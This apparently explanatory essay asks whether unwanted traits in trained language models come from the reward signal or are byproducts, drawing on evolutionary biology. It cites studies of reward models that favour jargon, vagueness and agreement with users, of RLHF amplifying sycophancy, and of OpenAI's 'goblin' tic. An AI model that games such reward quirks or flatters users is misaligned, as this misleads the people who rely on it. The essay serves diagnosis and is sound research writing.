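# Reward or byproduct: explaining unwanted traits in trained AI models

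## Reward, implicit bias and the idea of a byproduct

Trained AI models often have traits that their developers did not intend. A trait is any measurable regularity in a model's behaviour or internal workings, such as the length of its answers or how often it agrees with the user. When developers look for the cause of an unwanted trait, they usually suspect the reward first, which is the score that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. But training also produces traits that no reward favoured, which can come from the data, the design of the network or the arithmetic of the training algorithm. Biologists have argued for decades about how to distinguish similar causes in animals and plants, and machine-learning researchers have recently begun to apply their arguments to AI models.

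A chatbot asked for the capital of a country may reply with three paragraphs. One explanation is that longer answers scored higher in training, so training lengthened them. Another, which doesn't depend on longer answers scoring higher, is a quirk in the update rule, the formula that turns scores into changes to the model. The rule can penalise each word of a long wrong answer less than each word of a short one, which makes wrong answers drift longer. The two causes look much alike on a graph of answer length over the course of training, but they need different remedies. If the formula is at fault, adding a length penalty to the reward may well shorten answers, including some that needed to be long, but the fault will still be there in the next run.

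### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, the weights. It takes in a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and puts out a probability for every token that might come next. The weights start out random. At each position in a huge body of text, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that in fact follows, and computes a loss:

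$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next. To lower it, the program computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. These rates of change form the gradient, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Processing the whole text at every step would take too much computation, so the program uses a small random batch each time, and the method is then called stochastic gradient descent. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly and may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

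Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In fine-tuning, developers go on lowering the same kind of loss on a much smaller set of texts, typically prompts with good answers. In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to one prompt and mark the better one. Developers can adjust the model on those pairs directly, or they can train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer the raters would prefer and expresses the prediction as a number. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers. A reward model scores them, or a program does, for instance by checking a sum or running tests on a piece of code. The quantity to push up is the expected reward:

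$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)], \qquad \nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, which is the model treated as a probability distribution over outputs $y$. Training samples some answers and raises the probability of each in proportion to its reward. Most versions used in practice subtract the average reward first, so that answers with below-average reward become less likely.

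Loss and reward are easy to confuse. The loss measures how well the model predicts existing text, one token at a time. The reward scores text the model has just produced, usually with one number for the whole answer. An answer the model never samples gets no reward, however good it would have been.

Neither number determines what a network will learn, because many different settings of the weights fit the same training signal equally well. Many curves can pass through the same five points in the same way. These settings behave differently on new inputs. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one of these solutions over the others. The network's design, starting weights and optimiser all contribute to this bias. Its best-known part is simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple patterns first. Researchers often use the term implicit bias when the preference comes from the training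 procedure and appears nowhere in the loss or the reward.

### The question as a counterfactual

To judge whether the reward produced a trait, we can ask whether the trait would have appeared under a reward insensitive to it, meaning one that gives the same score to any two answers that differ only in that trait. Let $R$ be the actual reward, $R_0$ a version of it that is insensitive to the trait, and $T(R)$ the average level of the trait after training on $R$. Then $T(R) - T(R_0)$ is how much the reward's sensitivity to the trait contributed to that level.

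Suppose that answers average 200 tokens before reinforcement learning and 350 after it, and that a second run with the indifferent reward ends at 300. The reward for length then accounts for 50 of the 150 extra tokens, and the other 100 need another explanation. So the answer to the counterfactual question is generally an amount, and arguments over whether "the reward did it" are often arguments over how much. (Causes can also interact, in which case the shares need not add up neatly.)

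Indifference to a trait is a different thing from having no reward signal at all. If $R$ is the same constant $c$ for every answer, the expected update vanishes, because probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[c\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)] = c \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y) = c\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

A model trained this way should drift at random. If its answers grew steadily longer instead, the likely cause would be a difference between the working code and the formula.

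To explain a trait adaptively is to claim that it exists because it raised the reward. Any other explanation is non-adaptive. A byproduct is a trait that arose as a side effect of something else and was not itself favoured. Whether a trait counts as adaptive depends on the training signal in question. A base model given a passage full of spelling mistakes will tend to continue with more of them, because in human writing one mistake makes another more likely. This habit lowers the prediction loss, so it is adaptive for the loss. If it survives in the finished assistant, the reward may not explain it, since the reward was applied later and perhaps never affected the habit. A claim that training favoured a trait is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the training stage and the signal.

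### The spandrels of San Marco

In 1979 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin published "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm" in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society*. The paper starts with St Mark's Basilica in Venice. Setting a round dome on four arches leaves tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, between the arches and the dome. As Gould explains in *The Pattern of Life's History*, each of the four spandrels under the main dome of San Marco has a mosaic of an evangelist, with one of the four biblical rivers beneath him. The spandrels are "space left over", a side consequence of the decision to put a dome on arches, but the mosaics fit them so neatly that a visitor could think the spaces were made for the pictures.

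Gould and Lewontin thought that many of their colleagues reasoned like the visitor. They called this habit adaptationism and compared those who had it to Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who holds that noses exist to carry spectacles. In their view, the adaptationist divides an organism into separate traits and proposes a use for each. If a proposal fails, the adaptationist tries another and never tests the possibility that the trait has no use.

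They listed five alternatives. A trait can spread without selection, through random drift in a small population. It can accompany another trait that selection favoured, because genes have several effects and body parts grow in proportion to one another. The tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*, for example, may be a byproduct of its larger head and hind limbs. Selection can also spread a trait that doesn't make organisms better suited to their surroundings, such as a mutation that doubles the number of eggs they lay. Two species can evolve different but equally good solutions. The Indian rhinoceros has one horn and the African species have two, but one horn need not be better in Asia. Finally, a useful feature may be a later use of a part that already existed for structural or historical reasons, as with the mosaics.

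Gould later called the paper a critique of "panadaptationism", the view that natural selection is effectively responsible for every feature of an organism's form. The paper did not deny natural selection itself.

### Exaptation

Once the mosaic is up, the leftover space is useful. Whether that makes it an adaptation depends on what the word means. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, pointed out that biologists were using "adaptation" both for features that selection built for their present function and for features that are useful now, whatever their past. In an example they took from Darwin, the skull bones of a newborn mammal have not yet fused, and the open seams between them help the head through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles have the same seams, though they only have to climb out of a broken egg, so Darwin inferred that the seams arose from "the laws of growth" and that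 mammals later took advantage of them.

Gould and Vrba call such a feature an exaptation if it is useful now but selection either built it for another function or did not build it at all. A feature can change status several times. In a scenario for birds that they borrowed but did not vouch for, feathers began as insulation, then helped a small running animal catch insects, and only later served for flight. The black heron of Africa also spreads its wings to shade shallow water, which lets it see the fish. Its wings look no different from those of related herons that do not fish this way. The wing is an exaptation for shading, while the posture, which seems to have its own genetic basis, is an adaptation for fishing.

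Some biologists find the word "exaptation" unnecessary. Why Evolution Is True's *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015) gives the example of penguin wings, which went from flying to swimming, and argues that a change of function does not need a new term. That is a fair objection to the word, but the distinction is still useful for trained models, because whether a trait is useful now and whether the reward produced it call for different experiments. If suppressing a trait in the finished model lowers the score, the trait is useful now. Finding out whether the reward produced it requires studying the training run. For example, a base model might restate each question before answering because explanatory prose often does. If restating happens to help it get sums right, reinforcement learning will make the habit more frequent. The reward then explains how common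 the habit ends up being, and the text the model learned from explains why there was a habit to reinforce. An experiment on the finished model would show only that the habit helps.

### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober found the other relevant distinction, between selecting objects and selecting for a property, in one of his son's toys. Hodges' Model (2017), a blog, reproduces the 1984 passage. The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs with holes in them, large at the top and smaller further down. The balls inside come in several sizes, and balls of the same size happen to have the same colour. Shaking the cylinder sends the smallest balls, which are black, to the bottom. The toy has therefore selected balls that are both small and black, but it selects *for* smallness only, since colour doesn't affect whether a ball fits through a hole.

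Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait when the organisms that have it do better on average, for whatever reason. In reinforcement learning, there is selection for length if making an answer longer, without changing anything else about it, raises its reward. If correct answers happen to be long and the reward is for being correct, there is only selection of length. Answers get longer in both cases, but a reward that ignored length would have prevented this only in the first.

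Sober was defending the distinction against another philosopher, Jerry Fodor. Fodor had argued that when two traits always occur together, nothing in nature makes it true that selection was for one and not the other, because there is no Mother Nature with intentions and there are no general laws about which traits are fitter. Yet Fodor granted that the mechanism of a sorting toy determines which trait it selects for. If the holes are round and every round marble in the batch is red, a round green marble would still have gone through. Sober asked why the same should not be true of mechanisms in the wild, and mentioned the selection for DDT resistance in agricultural pests, for which biologists think they have excellent evidence. I think Sober has the better argument, at least for training, where people can experiment on the mechanism. For example, someone can write a long answer with no content,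 the equivalent of the round green marble, and see what score the scoring program gives it.

The toy misleads in one respect, because it is a sieve and holds things back. Luque (2016) objects in *From Toys to Games* that selection need not do this. He replaces the toy with a screen on which a blue ball makes two copies of itself in each generation and a red ball makes one. No ball disappears, yet by the seventh generation there are 547 blue balls and 53 red ones. Reinforcement learning is closer to this game than to the sieve, since it shifts probability from some answers to others without removing any.

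### The case for looking for a function first

The debate over adaptationism is older than the 1979 paper, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and the paper did not end it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also disputed the paper's account of the architecture. He argued that builders could have filled the corners in other ways and chose these curved triangles largely for their looks, so the spandrels of San Marco are adaptations. Steadman, in *The spandrels of San Marco or rather the pendentives*, answers that the curved triangles carry the load of the dome down to the columns, and that Dennett's alternatives, brackets and squinches, would have worked only for much smaller domes. The architecture is tangential to the biology, as Steadman says, but the dispute illustrates that "byproduct" is a causal claim too, and needs some evidence that the feature followed from something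 else.

Adaptationists have a good reply when it comes to biology. A researcher with a hypothesis about function knows what to measure, whereas "it is a byproduct" predicts very little until somebody names what it is a byproduct of. The history of biology also supports them. *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2001) quotes Dennett's observation that biologists have repeatedly found what looked like bad design and later realised that they had missed its point. It also quotes Ernst Mayr, who credited the question of what an organ is for with every advance in physiology. A functional hypothesis can be useful even when it is wrong. If researchers first work out the best possible design, the way the real organism falls short of it gives a clue to the other forces at work, which may be hard to discover more directly. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar has complained of a "spandrel fallacy",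 in which someone who has not yet looked for a function concludes that there is none.

Queller (1995) thought that Mayr and others had effectively answered Gould and Lewontin, and that the paper endured as "a rhetorical masterpiece". John Maynard Smith, one of the biologists Queller had in mind, was more generous. He thought the critique had forced adaptationists to provide evidence for their stories, though adaptationism remained the core of biological thinking.

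Part of the trouble is that people use "adaptationism" for different views, which Godfrey-Smith separates into three. Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is powerful and ubiquitous enough to predict most of what evolution produces. Explanatory adaptationism is the view that apparent design is the big question in biology and that selection answers it, however rare selection may be. Methodological adaptationism is advice to look for adaptation first. None of these implies another. Richard Dawkins can accept the finding that most molecular change is neutral, because he wants to explain the small remainder. George Williams believed strongly in selection but called adaptation an "onerous" concept and wanted biologists to invoke it only when they had to.

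All three have counterparts in machine learning. Someone may hold that the reward accounts for most traits of a post-trained model, that it accounts for the traits worth caring about, or only that engineers should check the reward first. The last is sensible advice, because engineers have the scoring program and can easily inspect it, but it doesn't support the claim that most traits come from the reward. Godfrey-Smith describes a test of the biological version of that claim, by Steven Orzack and Sober, that carries over quite well. A researcher builds a "censored" model that includes selection and leaves out everything else, then sees whether adding the other factors improves its predictions. An engineer could likewise try to predict the growth in answer length from the reward alone, then add the update rule and the starting model and see how much the prediction improves. Godfrey-Smith would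 also want a comparison with a rival model of equal complexity, such as one that includes only the update rule, since otherwise the reward could seem the best explanation only because no alternative was tested.

### Saphra's argument for watching training

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, brought the evolutionary argument to machine learning in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside neural networks, mostly by examining finished models. For instance, they find a component that responds to some point of grammar and conclude that the model relies on it. Saphra calls this creationism because it ignores how the model developed during training, and she compares the resulting explanations to just-so stories about how the leopard got his spots.

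A structure in a finished network may have lost its use, like the human tailbone. It may have helped something else develop, or it may be a side effect of training that was never useful. Early in training, language models behave much like simple tables of which word tends to follow which, and only later do they show more linguistic patterns, so early structures have plenty of opportunity to remain after they stop being useful. To address this, Saphra recommends repeating the analysis on several checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training.

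She had nearly made this mistake herself. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers many times from different random starts, and the resulting models fell into clusters that generalised differently. The runs seemed to have landed in different basins, separate low regions of the loss, but one cluster might just have held slower runs that would later join the others. Checkpoints showed that models at the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it as training continued, while some others moved to the better cluster.

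In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra uses the eggs of the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird, to show what good evidence looks like. The eggs have swirls and speckles that differ from one female to the next. European scientists took the markings for camouflage, but Charles Swynnerton proposed that they work as a signature, letting the prinia tell her own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. The evidence now favours his explanation. Species that such parasites often target have more individually distinctive markings than other birds, markings are more elaborate on continents with a longer history of parasitism, and host species that spread to islands without parasites gradually lose them. Swynnerton's explanation still treats the markings as an adaptation, so studying a trait's history can replace one function with another just as easily as it can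 reveal a byproduct.

Saphra's machine-learning example is about models that fill in missing words. Some of their attention heads, components that let the model draw on other words in the sentence, specialise in one grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its subject. Earlier researchers had identified these heads and shown that removing them hurt the model more than removing others. Across 25 models trained from different random seeds, however, Saphra and her co-authors found no significant correlation between the strength of this structure and either the loss or grammatical ability. This comparison of finished models suggested that the structure did not matter, but their observations of training suggested that it did. The structure appeared abruptly about 20,000 steps in, together with a steep drop in the loss, and grammatical ability jumped immediately afterwards. Grammatical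 ability stayed poor when they suppressed the structure throughout training, and the jump came earlier when they promoted it.

In the 2025 Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra described image classifiers in which single neurons respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats. If researchers prevent these neurons from forming during training, the classifier gets better, even though the neurons look indispensable. She suggested that they may be vestigial, meaning that they developed early and no longer matter, or even hold the model back.

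All these cases concern internal structures in networks trained on a loss. Her argument also applies to a chatbot's long answers, with the reward in place of the loss, but the examples do not show how often a behaviour that looks rewarded is actually a leftover.

### Where the analogy fails

The Gradient essay concedes that stochastic gradient descent "is not literally biological evolution", and some of the differences affect the argument. Natural selection works on a population. In Luque's account, Sober illustrates this with a school class that admits only children who read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the class can read at that level, but it didn't teach any of them to read. Gradient descent is more like teaching children to read, because it changes the weights of a single model. Saphra's 25 seeds never competed with one another, so they are a population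 only in the sense that a researcher can compare them.

Something like a population does exist one level down, among the answers a model might give. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer and a suitable choice of step, the probability of an answer changes as

$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\bigl(R(y) - \bar{R}\bigr)$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward. Biologists know this as the replicator equation, with fitness in place of reward. A real network has no separate number for each answer. All answers depend on the same weights, so pushing up one answer also moves others that nobody scored, and this gives side effects a route that the equation leaves out.

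Gradients are also directed, while mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs. In training on a loss, the program calculates which way to move every weight at every step, so improvement does not depend on chance changes. Reinforcement learning is between the two. Its updates have a direction too, but the program estimates it from answers the model happened to produce, and the reward can strengthen a behaviour only if it appears in those answers. Chance early in a run can therefore matter a good deal, but what the model learned in earlier training matters more.

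The most useful difference between evolution and training is that in training the selection criterion is written down. A developer can give the scoring program a padded answer and a plain one, remove whatever favours the padded one, and train again from the same checkpoint. Nobody can rerun evolution with feathers that do not insulate. Gould and Vrba admitted that a feature's origin is always harder to establish than its present use, and that the evidence is sometimes lost for good. The developer's test is harder when the reward comes from a reward model, because the criterion is then itself a network with its own quirks, and the human judgments behind it are harder to repeat than a program's scores. Large runs are also expensive. Outsiders have even less to work with. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that open up the internals of their models rarely release intermediate checkpoints,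 and that they release more than one training run of a large model even more rarely.

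## How a reward signal selects an unwanted trait

Developers can reward a trait without meaning to, and reinforcement learning then makes it more common. For an idealised version of training, an exact formula gives the size of this increase.

### The covariance result

A policy that pursues reward without limit may drift into text that scores well and reads badly. A common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

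$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The number $b$ is the price of moving apart, in units of reward. The best possible policy under this objective is

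$$\pi_b(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/b}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/b}$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that relies only on the fact that KL is never negative. Substituting $\pi_b$ into the definition of KL and rearranging gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = b \log Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_b)$$

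The term $b \log Z$ is the same for every policy, and the last term is zero only when $\pi = \pi_b$, so $\pi_b$ is the only optimal policy.

Now let $s(y)$ measure some trait of an answer, such as its length, or 1 if it contains a list and 0 if it doesn't. Write $\lambda = 1/b$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. Differentiating the formula for the best policy gives

$$\frac{d\pi_\lambda(y)}{d\lambda} = \pi_\lambda(y)\,\bigl(R(y) - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[R]\bigr)$$

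which is the replicator equation again, with $\lambda$ in place of time. Multiplying by $s(y)$ and summing over all answers gives the rate at which the trait's average changes:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[s] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[sR] - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[s]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[R] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(s, R)$$

So for a single prompt, the rate at which the trait increases equals its covariance with the reward among the answers the policy currently gives. For a set of prompts, the rate is the average of these covariances. It doesn't matter why the trait and the reward go together. If all of the answers have the trait, or none do, the covariance is zero and the trait's frequency doesn't change, whatever the reward.

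Real training only approximates this. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the algorithms developers use, such as PPO and GRPO, optimise substitutes for the penalised objective. The formula is best understood as the part of a trait's change that the reward would produce if the algorithm had no effect of its own.

### A gap of 0.1

Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain a list, an answer with a list scores 0.1 higher than one without, and nothing else affects the score. Let $b = 0.05$. The best policy then multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{0.1/0.05} = e^2 \approx 7.4$. The odds rise from 1:9 to about 7.4:9, so lists appear in about 45% of answers. With $b = 0.02$, they would appear in 94%.

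The effect depends on the reward gap divided by $b$, so a gap of 0.1 can matter even though it could easily look negligible to an engineer inspecting the scores. It also depends on the trait's starting frequency. At first the covariance is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.009$, and if it stayed there, the share of answers with lists would reach only 28%. The covariance grows as lists become more common, because a yes-or-no trait varies most when half the answers have it. A trait that started in one answer in a thousand would end up in about 0.7% of answers under the same reward, and probably nobody would notice it.

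When other things also affect the score, the odds of the trait are multiplied by the average of $e^{R/b}$ among answers with the trait, divided by its average among answers without it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives an equivalent result while studying why preference training can make models agree with users' mistakes more often. It points out that the exponential gives the very highest scores most of the weight, so a trait can spread even though it lowers the average score. Suppose every answer without the trait scores 0, while 99% of answers with it score −0.05 and the other 1% score 0.45. The trait then lowers the average score by 0.045. With $b = 0.5$ its odds shrink by about 8%, but with $b = 0.05$ they grow 81-fold. A real training run would find the rare high-scoring answers only if it sampled them. Comparing average scores therefore reliably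 predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is weak.

Shapira and colleagues also treat best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the model writes $N$ answers and a program returns the one with the highest reward. The corresponding formula is exact in this case. If $U(y)$ is the fraction of answers whose reward is no higher than that of $y$, the trait's average changes by $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(s, U^{N-1})$. Best-of-$N$ doesn't change the model's weights, so an update rule can't be the reason a trait becomes more common under it.

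### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for a model in training. Let $\omega(y)$ be the probability of an answer after an update divided by its probability before. The trait's average $T$ then changes by

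$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\, \Delta s]$$

The covariance is the selection term. The other term, transmission, covers any change the update makes to the trait score of the same answer. It is zero for traits visible in the text, because an answer with a list still has a list after the update. It can matter for traits inside the network, because an update can change how the network represents the same text.

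For a small step in the idealised training above, $\omega$ is roughly $1 + \Delta\lambda\,(R - \bar{R})$, and the selection term becomes $\Delta\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, s)$. In general, though, Price's covariance is between the trait and the change in probability, whatever caused that change. If a faulty update rule were lengthening answers, long answers would have $\omega$ above one and the equation would still hold. Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting mechanism and note that it can't forecast the rest of a run.

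For this reason their most striking result, a 0.98 correlation between predicted and measured changes, is mainly evidence that they sampled enough answers to estimate the covariance well. Their evidence about reward comes from other results. In a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, they made the reward depend on a hidden quality and gave some answers a label that had no effect on the reward. The label spread when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was more common among bad ones. They then trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, rewarding correct answers, and tracked 15 features of its internal activity over 20 updates. Features associated with correct answers before training generally became more active, those associated with wrong answers became less active, and unrelated features ended up close to where they started. The correlation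 between a feature and reward before training thus generally predicted the direction in which the feature changed.

Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to say what counts as a side effect. They trained models on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in the prompt, and again rewarded only correct answers. Models whose training suggestions were right at least half the time followed nearly every wrong suggestion in the test, while those whose suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time did not learn to follow them. Soubki and colleagues class the habit as a hitchhiker, because the reward did not depend on agreement with the suggestion. But with four options, a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing, so copying it helped a model that was poor at arithmetic earn the reward, and in Sober's terms there was selection for copying.

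### Regressing reward on several traits

A covariance can't show which of two correlated traits earns the reward. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) describes this problem in biology, where a trait may cause high fitness, high fitness may cause the trait, or a third factor may cause both. In 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold proposed regressing fitness on several traits at once as a partial remedy. *Reproductive success of captively bred and naturally spawned Chinook salmon* is a typical application. It measures fitness as the number of a fish's offspring that return as adults, and the traits are body size and date of arrival at the spawning grounds. Regressing fitness on one trait gives a differential, which mixes the trait's own effect with the effects of anything correlated with it. To get each trait's effect with the other held fixed, called its gradient, fitness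 is regressed on both.

The same calculation works for reward. Scale every trait to have mean 0 and variance 1, let $P$ be the matrix of correlations between the traits, and let $c$ hold the covariance of each trait with the reward. The vector of gradients is $\beta = P^{-1}c$. Suppose length and list use correlate at 0.6, and their covariances with reward are 0.5 and 0.3. Then

$$\beta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.64} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 - 0.18 \\ 0.3 - 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

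Lists covary with reward only because long answers tend to contain them, and $0.6 \times 0.5$ accounts for the whole 0.3. There is selection for length but only selection of lists, which will still become more common in training as a byproduct. A developer who penalised lists would therefore be targeting the wrong trait.

This conclusion depends on having measured the right traits. *Water availability as an agent of selection in introduced populations*, a study of flowering time in thale cress, also includes the number of basal branches in its regression, because leaving out a correlated trait can distort the result. Suppose raters respond only to completeness, meaning how much of the question an answer covers. Suppose also that completeness correlates at 0.8 with length and 0.48 with lists, and that its gradient is 0.625 while the other two gradients are zero. Length then covaries with reward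 at $0.8 \times 0.625 = 0.5$ and lists at $0.48 \times 0.625 = 0.3$, the same figures as before. An analyst who had not measured completeness would wrongly conclude that raters were rewarding length itself.

Traits that are too closely correlated cause a different problem. Few answers have one without the other, so the coefficients become unstable. The usual check is the variance inflation factor, which is 1 for a trait uncorrelated with the others. *Selection for fewer, water- and carbon-conservative needles in black spruce trees* reports factors below 2.3 for a regression with ten traits, against a conservative limit of 3. The factor is about 1.6 in the example with length and lists.

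Where possible, it is better to change the trait and see what happens to fitness. In a 1982 experiment recounted by Soubki and colleagues, Malte Andersson cut feathers from the tails of some male long-tailed widowbirds and glued them to the tails of others. The males with lengthened tails mated more successfully. This suggests that females were choosing the tail itself, although the paper presents it as merely correlated with fitness. The equivalent for a reward model is to rewrite an answer and score it again.

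### What reward models favour

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran this kind of test for five features: length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature. Because rewriting also introduces other changes, the model then reversed the exaggeration in a second rewrite, and the researchers compared the two rewritten versions. They collected human judgements on 100 pairs for each feature, and tested four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges.

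The automated preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the exaggerated features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and at −0.12 with people's. Jargon and vagueness produced the most disagreement, over 50% in the reward models. The reward models also strongly preferred lists, but this largely matched the human judges' preferences.

Part of the gap may come from how strongly the rewrites exaggerate each feature. One sample rewrite turns "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" into "hemodynamic homeostasis", and people who would accept ordinary technical vocabulary may well dislike that. People favoured jargon more in the reward models' training data than they did in the rewritten pairs. When only one of two answers in that data used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they chose it 65.5% of the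 time. Bharadwaj and colleagues think the reward models turned these mild preferences into much stronger ones. Adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had the exaggerated feature reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, although disagreement rose slightly for lists and for answers that agree with the user. Changing the training data can therefore at least shift the bias.

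Not every reward model favors long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on correct answers to school mathematics questions. Each answer had a concise version, averaging 171 words, and a verbose one, averaging 477, and the test measured how often the models ranked each version above a wrong answer. An older model performed at chance with the concise version and much better with the verbose one. Several newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, and the models sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. If a chatbot trained with one of these newer models gives long answers, the length probably has another cause.

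Fein and colleagues found a more uniform bias against hedging. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, and when both answers were wrong, all five models scored the one without the hedge higher. The researchers reduced the biases about length, hedging and answer order by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activity, but this worked less well for the biases towards agreement with the user and the writing style of particular language models.

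All these tests start with a feature that somebody already suspected. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models propose reasons why one answer outscored another. A reason passed only if adding the feature it cited to the losing answer raised that answer's score, and removing the feature from the winning answer lowered the winner's score. Only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's reasons passed, compared with 38% to 48% of those from models that He and colleagues trained for the task. Some failures may be due to clumsy rewriting, but a plausible explanation for a high score seems to be wrong, or at least unconfirmed, more often than not.

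### OpenAI's goblins

Finding a bias in a reward model doesn't prove that the bias caused a given trait in a finished chatbot. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes an attempt to establish that link for a verbal tic, which *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the situation requires.

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming. With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more frequent, and this time they were concentrated among users who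 had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting whose system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the conversation) called for a playful, enthusiastic mentor.

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. The system prompt could explain some of this even without any effect from training, since a model told to be whimsical will use whimsical words. But the mentions had been increasing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying them.

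The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. If its scores had not depended on the words or on other features that tend to accompany them, the figure should have been around half.

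Comparing answers to the same task is a good way to find a covariance, and the covariance result implies that goblins would spread under this reward. It doesn't show whether there was selection for goblins, meaning that mentioning them raised the score, or only selection of them, meaning that they accompanied something else that did. A playful answer is more likely to score well under a reward for playfulness and also more likely to mention a goblin. OpenAI's wording supports both readings. The company writes in one place that it unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures, and in another that it rewarded a playful style and some of the rewarded examples contained the tic. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" in a few hundred of these answers and scoring them again could help distinguish the two, but the post reports no such test.

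### How the habit reached other prompts

The Nerdy reward applied only to training examples with the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions were in other responses. OpenAI tracked the mention rate over training and found that it rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt.

The likely reason is that a network answers every prompt with the same weights. Suppose training reinforces answer $y$ to prompt $x$, which scored $A$ above average. To a first approximation, the log-probability of another answer $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ then changes by

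$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, A\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

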